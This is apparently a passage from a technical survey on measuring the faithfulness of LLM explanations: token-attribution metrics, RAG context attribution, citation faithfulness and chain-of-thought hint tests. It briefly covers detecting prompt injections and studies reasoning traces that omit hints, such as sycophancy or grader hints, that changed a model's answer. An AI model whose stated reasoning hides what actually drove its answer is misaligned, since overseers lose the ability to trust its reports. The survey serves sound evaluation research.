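Higher scores are better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Keeping the important tokens changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, removing them gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the all-zero input gives 0.5 each. The distances from the original output are 0.100, 0.255 and 0.325, so Soft-NS is 0.69 and Soft-NC is 0.79. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because removing some tokens may change the output more than removing all of them.

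Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that Soft-NS and Soft-NC are both biased toward larger importance scores, even when the ranking of tokens is the same. The sufficiency test keeps more tokens when the average score is higher. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 rank four tokens in the same order as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the test keeps three tokens on average with the larger scores and one with the smaller. Keeping more tokens usually leaves the output closer to the original, which raises Soft-NS. The comprehensiveness test removes more tokens when the scores are larger, which usually raises Soft-NC.

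In the extreme case, a method can score well on both tests without distinguishing any token from another. If it gives every token a score of 1, the sufficiency test removes nothing and Soft-NS is 1, its maximum. The comprehensiveness test removes everything, and Soft-NC is also 1.

Huang and Chan measured the effect with Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews. One of the methods, Grad-ELLM, is their own and combines gradients with attention:

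| Method | Average words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores had the second-highest Soft-NS, although they contain no information about the model. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, published three months later, still used Soft-NC and Soft-NS for its main results. A reader would need each method's average score to tell whether such a comparison was fair.

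### Fixing the share of tokens kept

Huang and Chan correct the bias by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the scores have the same average π for every method:

(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. Keeping half the tokens on average (π = 0.5) requires an α of about 2.56 for the larger scores in the example and 0.48 for the smaller ones. The larger scores become 0.76, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.27, and the smaller ones become 0.64, 0.56, 0.46 and 0.33. Both sets now keep two tokens on average, but the values still differ, so two methods with the same ranking can get different results if one separates the tokens more sharply.

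Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. These are the averages over two sets of film reviews, a set of yes-or-no questions and two text-generation tasks, with higher values being better:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: sufficiency | Llama-3.1-8B: comprehensiveness | Mistral-7B: sufficiency | Mistral-7B: comprehensiveness |
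|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
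| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

No method was clearly best on sufficiency. Every method beat random scores, but most were within 0.02 of one another, and only input-times-gradient was among the top three for both models. In Huang and Chan's example curves, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept at least half the tokens. The model may need that much context to do the task at all, or the methods may rank the most important tokens in the wrong order, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

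Grad-ELLM had the highest comprehensiveness for both models, but this is weak evidence that it is the best method. For Llama, its lead comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where its comprehensiveness was 2.398, compared with 1.888 for random importance scores. Values this far above 1 mean that removing some tokens changed the output much more than removing all of them, and they dominate the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average would be 0.550, behind value zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). For Mistral, it led DeepLIFT by only 0.003.

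For each model and dataset, Huang and Chan also chose the number of model layers that made Grad-ELLM perform best, but they ran most of the other methods with default settings. A fairer comparison would tune every method on one set of examples and test it on another.

They argue that the corrected measures don't simply reward methods that spread their scores over many tokens, because random scores are the most evenly spread and perform poorly. This argument holds for sufficiency but not for comprehensiveness, where random scores beat attention, value zeroing and ReAGent on Llama, and input-times-gradient and the plain gradient on Mistral. Random scores also beat three gradient-based methods on comprehensiveness in a further test on Llama-3.1-70B. A method's comprehensiveness score therefore means little without the random baseline for comparison.

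The methods ranked differently on other removal tests. On the three classification datasets, Huang and Chan measured how often the predicted label changed as they inserted tokens in order of importance. Grad-ELLM came seventh of nine for both models, ahead of only ReAGent and random scores. Huang and Chan attribute this to Grad-ELLM's evenly spread scores, because small errors can easily change their order. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues had similarly found that popular faithfulness metrics correlate weakly and that the top method on one is often the bottom on another.

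The correction also doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs, because each random draw still replaces whole embeddings with zeros. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the resulting inputs may differ from any naturally occurring text. In one variation, they kept the attention weights from the original input so that the remaining tokens couldn't receive more attention when others were removed. Grad-ELLM then fell from first to seventh on comprehensiveness for Llama, so some of its apparent advantage on that model depended on how the model redirected its attention after the removal.

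### Training a model on inputs with parts missing

If the difficulty is that models have never seen incomplete inputs, developers can include such inputs in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a model built by their company, Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by reconstructing text in which a mask token has replaced some words. The share of masked words varies randomly between none and all, so the model learns to work with both small and large gaps.

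Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance (agreement), and the intervention must be of a kind the model encountered in training (validity). Masking a word in Steerling-8B's input satisfies validity. Replacing a word with a zero vector or padding token doesn't satisfy it for ordinary language models, which never learned to treat these as missing information.

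Even for a model trained this way, a mask means a word is unknown, not that the writer left it out. A well-trained model can infer a predictable word from its context, so masking that word will barely change the answer even if the model relied on it. The scores of Shilpika and colleagues have the same limitation.

Madsen and colleagues compute their token scores with integrated gradients, using the mask token's embedding as the baseline, rather than by masking one word at a time. Only the two ends of the path from that baseline to the real word are states the model was trained on, although they describe the whole path that way. The points in between match no word. Their main interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts and don't show how accurately the token scores predict the effect of masking. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests with the mask token would be a natural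 next step, since this model was trained on inputs containing that token.

Masked training seems practical. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. But masked training doesn't help explain an answer from an existing model, because fine-tuning that model on masked text would produce a different model from the one that gave the answer.

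With an existing model, testers can repeat a removal test in several ways, such as deleting words or replacing them with whitespace or plausible alternatives. If the ranking of attribution methods stays the same, it is less likely to result from the model's reaction to one kind of damaged text. Testers who can train a model can also use a test that doesn't involve removal. Bastings and colleagues, whose method Sarpong and Commey describe, plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label. They confirm that the trained model uses the word, then check whether each attribution method ranks it near the top. The tester knows part of the right answer in advance, but a method that finds a planted word may still miss the subtler combinations of words that a model uses in ordinary text.

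## Attributing an answer to supplied documents

Before answering a question, many systems search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the model's prompt along with the question. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

A statement in an answer can be attributed to the passages that caused the model to write it, which *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls contributive attribution, or to the passages that support it, which is corroborative attribution. If a model misreads a passage and gives the wrong date, that passage caused the statement but doesn't support it.

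### ContextCite

ContextCite estimates what caused a statement by fitting a linear surrogate to the effects of removing text:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with a probability of one half and delete the rest.
3. Record the original response's probability p under the shortened prompt. To explain one sentence of a long answer, record only that sentence's probability, given the text before it.
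4. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times, then fit a linear equation that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. Each source's weight is its score.

Log-odds suit a linear equation because they have no upper or lower limit. They nearly equal the log-probability when a response is improbable, but differ from it when the response is probable. If the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-probability drops by 0.009 but the log-odds drop by 2.31.

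Suppose a prompt contains three sentences, and the probability of the response "Canberra" depends on which ones remain:

| Sentences kept | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| A, B | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| A, C | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| A | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| B, C | 0.15 | −1.73 |
| B | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| C | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| None | 0.15 | −1.73 |

An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight rows gives A a weight of 2.64, B 0.57 and C −0.33. ContextCite instead uses LASSO, a regression method that penalises the total size of the weights and sets small ones to zero. A penalty that shrinks each weight by 0.4 would leave A with 2.24, B with 0.17 and C with 0.

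The penalty lets the method score many sentences from few runs. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences from 32 runs. Many sets of 98 weights fit 32 results exactly, and LASSO favours a set in which few sentences matter. They found that this is usually realistic, since for most sentences, removing that one sentence changed the response's probability by less than a factor of two. Single words were harder to score, perhaps because their effects depend more on one another.

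One use of attribution is finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the injected text had the highest attribution score more than 95% of the time. Their detailed results support this for Llama-3-8B, at about 99%, but not for Phi-3-mini, at 90% for handwritten attacks and 85% for computer-optimised ones.

### The two standard scores

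The top-k log-probability drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale:

top-k drop = ln P(response | full context) − ln P(response | context without the k highest-scored sources)

In the example, removing A lowers the probability of the response from 0.75 to 0.15, so the top-1 drop is ln 5 = 1.61. Removing both A and B lowers it to 0.10, so the top-2 drop is 2.01. A method that ranked C first would get a top-1 drop of −0.06, because the response becomes more likely without C.

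The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once. The tester removes several random sets of sources and predicts each result by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is Spearman's rank correlation between these predictions and the response's actual probabilities. Suppose another method scores A, B and C as 3, 2 and 1:

| Sentences kept | Predicted effect | Actual probability |
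|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 0.80 |
| A, C | 4 | 0.60 |
| A | 3 | 0.65 |
| B | 2 | 0.20 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 |

The predictions put the second and third rows in the wrong order, so the LDS is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. The least-squares weights predict the correct order and get an LDS of 1.

With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both the LDS and the top-1 drop, for Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. But like infidelity, each score favours the method that removes text in the same way as the score, so the LDS favours ContextCite and the top-1 drop favours leave-one-out.

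### Reducing the number of runs

ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 times for each context it explains. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do most of this work once, in advance. Their method, AT2, computes the score of source s from the attention weights:

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × aₕ(s)

Here aₕ(s) is head h's attention weight on source s, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the response's tokens. The coefficient θₕ sets how much that head counts. A simple average counts every head equally, although only some heads pick out the relevant words. That average worked fairly well for some models and badly for others.

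To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes random parts of each of 2,000 training examples 32 times and adjusts θ until the summed scores correlate with the observed log-odds. This takes about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response takes less than half a forward pass, so AT2 saves compute overall after about 2,000 responses, compared with a method that uses 32 passes per response.

AT2 performed about as well as a surrogate fitted separately to each example with many removals, even when AT2's training examples came from a general collection of instructions instead of the task being tested. However, it needs access to the model's internals. Its coefficients come from removal effects, so it also defines a passage's importance by the effect of removing it.

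Testers who have only log-probabilities can choose more carefully which sentences to remove. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) keep updating an estimate of each sentence's weight and its uncertainty. Before each run, they draw a plausible weight for every sentence and keep the sentences whose draws are positive, which concentrates the runs on promising combinations. With 40 runs of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, their method had a top-1 drop of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for SHAP and 0.43 for ContextCite. ContextCite may have been at a disadvantage because it fitted log-odds, while the other two fitted log-probability, which the test measures.

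None of these methods guarantees how close its scores are to the true removal effects. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove such a guarantee for leave-one-out. It holds with high probability if the model's output is "stable", which roughly means that complex interactions between partly suppressed tokens have small effects. The number of runs needed for an error of about ε is then proportional to √ln(1/ε) / ε, regardless of prompt length. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 14 times as many runs. Each run also computes derivatives, so it takes more compute than a forward pass and requires access to the model's weights. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, which is much smaller than the models that most RAG systems use.

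### When the model already knows the answer

All these methods depend on removal, so they have the same problem as the removal tests on biographies. A model can often give the same answer from what it learned in training. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.95 in a model that doesn't know the fact. Removing the passage lowers the answer's log-probability by 2.94. In a model that gives the answer a probability of 0.94 without the passage and 0.95 with it, removing the passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.01.

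*ContextCite* includes a possible case. When asked which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, Llama-3-8B correctly named the Liberal Party, but the highest-scoring sentence in the supplied article scored only 0.04. When the same model summarized a news article, the top sentence scored 34. The Askin score may be low because Llama may have learned his party in training, or because several sentences in the article may have indicated it.

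The standard scores don't detect this problem. If removing a supporting passage has no effect, a score of zero predicts that result perfectly, which improves the LDS. Ranking such a passage highly does not improve the top-k drop.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the problem by controlling what the model knew. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts held back from fine-tuning. When the models answered without passages, fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

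Two of their measures use the original model, before fine-tuning, and count correct answers instead of probabilities:

gain = accuracy with all passages − accuracy with none

utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / gain

If accuracy is 40% with no passages, 60% with all, 50% with only the top passage and 55% with all the others, utility is 0.5 (the top passage alone adds 10 of the 20 points gained) and removal impact is 0.25 (removing it loses 5 of the 20). Both metrics are closely related to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so they also rely on removal. They avoid the problem only to the extent that the original model lacks the knowledge.

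A third measure compares how a method ranks the passages for the original and fine-tuned models:

agreement = Σ_d 0.5^d × A_d

A_d is the share of the top d passages that the two rankings have in common. Half of the weight falls on the first place, so swapping only the top two passages lowers agreement from 1 to 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Agreement | Utility, k = 1 | Removal impact, k = 1 | Utility, k = 3 | Removal impact, k = 3 |
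|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring parts, and TokenShapley compares the hidden states of the response with those of the context. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.42 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.37 to 0.56 for Qwen3-32B.

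Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows as well as on the context. The agreement figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Two random rankings of six passages would have an average agreement of about 0.33, so agreement for some of these methods is barely above chance. Noisy scores alone could make the rankings differ that much. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated text and measuring agreement again would show how much of the change comes from the new knowledge.

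The scores themselves are better evidence. After fine-tuning, they shifted downwards for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all use the response's probability, but changed only slightly for TokenShapley, which does not use it.

### How many questions lie behind the ratios

In the Llama results for k = 1, 2 and 3, all 18 utility and removal-impact values for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding. This would happen if the passages had improved the model's results by a net eight questions. One question would then change a ratio by 0.125, which is the difference between ContextCite's and AttriBoT's utility at k = 1.

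The pattern would also appear if the researchers had rounded accuracy to whole percentage points and the gain was eight points. Each step would then represent about 20 of the 1,987 questions. The Qwen3-8B values fit the same explanation with 43 steps instead of eight, so that model's ratios are less coarse. The published figures don't show whether a step is one question or one percentage point.

TokenShapley's values for Llama aren't multiples of one eighth, although the gain should be the same for every method, so the methods may not have been tested on the same questions. TracLLM's results are also erratic. Removing its top passage eliminated 75% of Llama's gain, but removing its top two eliminated only 38%. The second passage might have been misleading, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. The Llama ratios are too coarse to rank the four methods.

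Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. They labelled a passage as already known if its score was relatively low. This was right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing, with a best result of 52%. The failure is unsurprising, because a low score can also mean that a passage is irrelevant. The labels may be unreliable too. Trinh and colleagues describe the test's questions and answers as drawn from the fine-tuning data, and a model that had memorised the answers would need none of the passages, including those from the held-back texts.

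### Whether a low score is a mistake

Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a low score correct here, because context attribution should not credit any part of the context when a model answers from what it learned in training. On this view, the low scores after fine-tuning are accurate because the passages no longer affect the answer. Trinh and colleagues count agreement between the two models in a method's favour, which assumes that a passage's score should stay the same after the model learns its content. That assumption is reasonable if the score measures whether a passage supports the answer, but not if it measures whether the passage caused the model to give it.

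A near-zero score in a removal test shows that the answer would barely change without the passage, but not that the model ignored the passage. An answer stored in the model's weights acts like a duplicate document that the tester cannot remove. Shapley values credit both of two duplicate documents only because the tester can observe each one without the other. When the duplicate is in the weights, every removal method gives the passage a score near zero, even if the model took the answer from the passage.

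A tester can at least detect this by running the model with no documents. If the model still gives the same answer with high probability, low attribution scores don't show whether the passages support the answer.

The sentences that cause a model's answer often also support it. Pan and colleagues tested their method on 200 HotpotQA questions for which people had marked the supporting sentences. The method's highest-scoring sentence was one of these for 78% of the questions, compared with 68% for SHAP and about 6% for random scores. For the other 22%, support needs to be checked separately.

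### Citation precision and recall

Many RAG systems have the model cite its sources as it writes. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, by Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), introduced ALCE, an early benchmark for these citations. Testers usually use an entailment model to check that the cited passage implies the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe two measures:

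citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation recall = statements with a correct citation / all statements

Suppose an answer makes four statements and contains five citations. If four of the citations support their statements, and those four cover three of the statements, precision is 4/5 = 0.8 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Here the entailment model only needs to check whether the passage entails the statement, not the reverse, because a passage can support a statement and also contain other information.

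Trivial citations can raise both measures. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. The model's answer has five citations for the word "novel" and the title, but none for "three months", the fact the user wanted. If the cited documents all mention the novel and its title, precision is 1. Recall is 2/3 if the tester counts three statements, but this score doesn't show that the missing citation is the important one.

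Neither measure runs the model again, so neither can show what caused the answer. That also makes them immune to the problem of stored knowledge, because a passage supports a statement regardless of what the model knows. Together with a removal test, they separate four cases:

| | Removing the passage changes the answer | Removing it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the statement | The answer depends on the passage | The model may know the fact, or another passage states it |
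| The passage doesn't support the statement | The model may have misread it or followed an injected instruction | The passage is probably irrelevant |

Some newer work combines the two approaches. SelfCite, a 2025 method, trains models to cite by rewarding them based on the effects of removing text. Trinh and colleagues warn that stored knowledge can distort such rewards.

### Correct citations that the model may not have used

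Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was in the prompt, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A correct citation can fail the third condition. For example, a model that knows Berlin is the capital of Germany might write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that contains the same fact, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The text would look the same if the model had taken the answer from the document.

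Some systems make it unavoidable. If software writes the answer first and then searches for documents to support it, the citations cannot show where the answer came from. A model that writes its answer and citations together might cite faithfully, so Wallat and colleagues tested one of these, Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG:

1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using five retrieved documents and citing them.
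2. The researchers took a short phrase with a citation from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answered again with the altered document in the prompt.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

A bare phrase gives no evidence for the claim, so they took a citation to the altered document as a sign that the model was matching words:

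| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Document that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The model repeated the original phrase in only 63% to 70% of its new answers, and the figure for random documents covers only those cases (116 of 936).

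The experiment measured the share of altered documents that the model cited, which was as high as 57%. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but that is a different quantity, and ordinary documents don't have stray phrases added to them. A new citation also doesn't show that the original one was unfaithful, because the model could have read the answer in one document and then cited every document that contained the phrase. In the second and third rows, the document was already on a related topic, so the phrase and the existing text together may sometimes have supported the answer.

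The experiment shows that Command R+ often cited documents because they contained the right words. Cohere's procedure may encourage this, since the model first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. The results cover one model from 2024, which the researchers compressed to fit on a single processor, so newer systems may behave differently.

Changing what a document says can be more informative than adding a phrase to the document or removing the document entirely. A tester could edit the document about Germany to say that the capital is Bonn. If the model then answers "Bonn", the answer came from the document, even though the model could probably have answered "Berlin" without it. If the model still answers "Berlin" and cites the edited document, the citation is wrong and the answer must have come from somewhere else.

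## Testing a model's written explanations against its behaviour

Besides citing documents, a model can explain an answer in its own words. A self-explanation is a claim about which parts of the prompt mattered and how they led to the answer. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application and writes that the applicant's income is too low. If this explanation is faithful, a much higher income should change the recommendation. Changing the applicant's postcode, which the explanation doesn't mention, should have no effect. A tester can make each change separately and run the model again.

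Some self-explanations come after the answer, while step-by-step reasoning comes before it. Only text before the answer can influence it, so some of the tests below apply only to reasoning.

### Adding a hint

A hint test gives the model a reason to change its answer, then checks whether its reasoning mentions that reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the procedure:

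1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

If a model changes its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and its explanations mention the hint in 50 of those cases, its mention rate is 25%. The other 800 questions are excluded, so two models' rates are usually calculated on different sets of questions.

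The test's main strength is that only the hint changes, so the tester knows one probable cause of a new answer. A few answers may still change by chance, so the tester should also repeat the original question as a baseline.

### Editing the question

Counterfactual edits apply the same idea to ordinary words. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) insert a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the new word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. For example, adding "broken" before "guitar" in "a man is playing a guitar" might change a model's answer about whether he is making music. An explanation that mentions only the man's posture would then count as unfaithful.

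An explanation that repeats the whole question would always pass, because it would include every inserted word. A randomly inserted word may leave the answer unchanged, in which case the trial provides no evidence about the explanation.

### Editing the reasoning

Other tests change the reasoning and leave the question alone. Zaman and Srivastava use four edits from Lanham and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023):

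| Edit | What the tester does | Result that counts as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts off the reasoning and asks for an answer | The answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning and lets the model continue | The answer changes |

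Testers can also measure how much the answer's probability changes. If replacing the reasoning with dots lowers it from 0.95 to 0.70, the drop is 0.25 even though the answer stays the same.

An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the written reasoning, but the reasoning may still be accurate. A model that can multiply 7 by 8 without writing anything down will answer 56 with or without its steps. As in other removal tests, the answer may change simply because the altered text is unusual.

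### CC-SHAP

CC-SHAP compares the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank introduced it in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). The tester estimates Shapley values for each prompt token's effect on the answer, then for its effect on each token of the explanation, and combines the latter into one set of scores. With a for the answer's scores and e for the explanation's, cosine similarity measures how well the two match:

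similarity = Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² × √Σᵢ eᵢ²)

Suppose a prompt consists of a professor's opinion, a question and a list of options, and each part is scored by how much it contributed to the model's output. For the answer, the scores are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the scores for the explanation are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.99. If they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.26, which suggests that the explanation relied mainly on the question while the answer relied mainly on the professor's opinion.

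A high similarity score doesn't establish that the explanation is true. The explanation "I ignored the professor's opinion" might depend heavily on the professor's opinion, because the model wouldn't have written it otherwise. If the answer also depended on that opinion, the score would be high even though the explanation was false.

### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. In a simulatability test, a simulator (a person or another model) predicts the answers of the model being explained, with and without the explanation. The simplest score is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

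An explanation can reveal the answer it was written for, so it is more informative to have the simulator predict the model's answers to altered questions. For example, after reading that a loan applicant's income was too low, the simulator might predict the model's recommendation for the same applicant with twice the income.

The normalised simulatability gain divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

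G = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the simulator's accuracy with and without the explanation. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% gives a G of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, and raising it from 90% to 94% gives 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40. A misleading explanation lowers accuracy, which makes G negative. When the simulator is already very accurate without the explanation, small changes in accuracy change G a lot. For example, a fall from 98% to 97% gives −0.01 / 0.02 = −0.5.

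The gain also depends on which altered questions the tester uses. Suppose a model uses a shortcut that gives the same answers as the correct rule on all of them. An explanation that states the correct rule would help the simulator, even though the model never used the rule. To detect this, the tester needs some questions where the rule and the shortcut lead to different answers.

### Three classifiers, one set of reasoning traces

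The last step of a hint test requires a judgement about what counts as mentioning the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, studied how much this judgement affects the result. He gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with five types of hint, and collected 10,276 reasoning traces in which the model had switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then labelled every trace:

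- **Pattern matching.** Software searched for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It labelled 74.4% of traces faithful.
- **Pattern matching plus a panel.** Three language models voted on the traces that matched no pattern. This raised the rate to 82.6%.
- **Claude Sonnet 4.** This LLM judge decided whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. It labelled 69.7% faithful.

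The highest and lowest rates are 12.9 percentage points apart on identical data. The gap varied greatly between types of hint:

| Hint | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Traces with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.5% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer (consistency) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 49.1% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 29.3% |
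| Answer obtained without permission (unethical) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 17.7% |
| Answer in grading code (grader) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 19.2% |

Two classifiers can produce similar rates while disagreeing about many individual traces. On grader hints, the two classifiers' rates differ by only 2.9 points, but the classifiers disagreed on 19% of the traces. The panel version accepted 313 traces that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted 230 that the panel version rejected, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the overall rates.

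For sycophancy hints, the panel version accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only two that the panel version rejected. Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.06, but it could not have exceeded 0.064 given how many traces each classifier accepted. The low value therefore reflects different standards and provides little evidence about whether either classifier labelled traces at random.

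In a typical example from Young, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own analysis also leads to B. Pattern matching accepts this reasoning because it mentions the professor. Claude rejects it because it presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Young considers both standards defensible. But every trace in the set comes from a model that changed its answer after seeing the hint, so reasoning that credits an independent analysis probably misreports the cause. Claude's standard is therefore closer to faithfulness, if faithfulness means reporting what produced the answer.

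Claude's labels may still be wrong. It counted a vague reference to "the expected format" as acknowledging a metadata hint, and Young had no human labels to check any of the classifiers against.

The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the panel version, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to show how stable such rankings are.

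Published rates can differ even more. Young cites a 39% rate for DeepSeek-R1 from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues. His own rates were 74.8% with Claude and 94.8% with the panel version. The prompts and model versions also differed, so the classifier may explain only part of the gap. Young recommends reporting a range from at least two classifiers, along with the full instructions for any LLM judge.

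### Whether omitting a hint proves unfaithfulness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model's written reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they hold that any explanation leaves things out, so they distinguish an incomplete explanation, which omits a cause, from an unfaithful one, which doesn't match the model's computation.

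Zaman and Srivastava tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata, and black squares marking the correct option in the examples and the hinted option in the question. In every setting, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning traces unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the traces labelled unfaithful. One replaced the reasoning with dots. The other retrained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, and counted the reasoning as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer. Each test labelled some of these traces faithful, in some cases more than half, depending on the model and hint.

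This shows that the metrics disagree, but results from the two additional tests do little to corroborate each other. The forgetting test covers only cases where the model gives the same answer without its reasoning, most of which would fail the dots test. A trace that passes the forgetting test will therefore usually fail the dots test, and the forgetting test usually won't cover a trace that passes the dots test.

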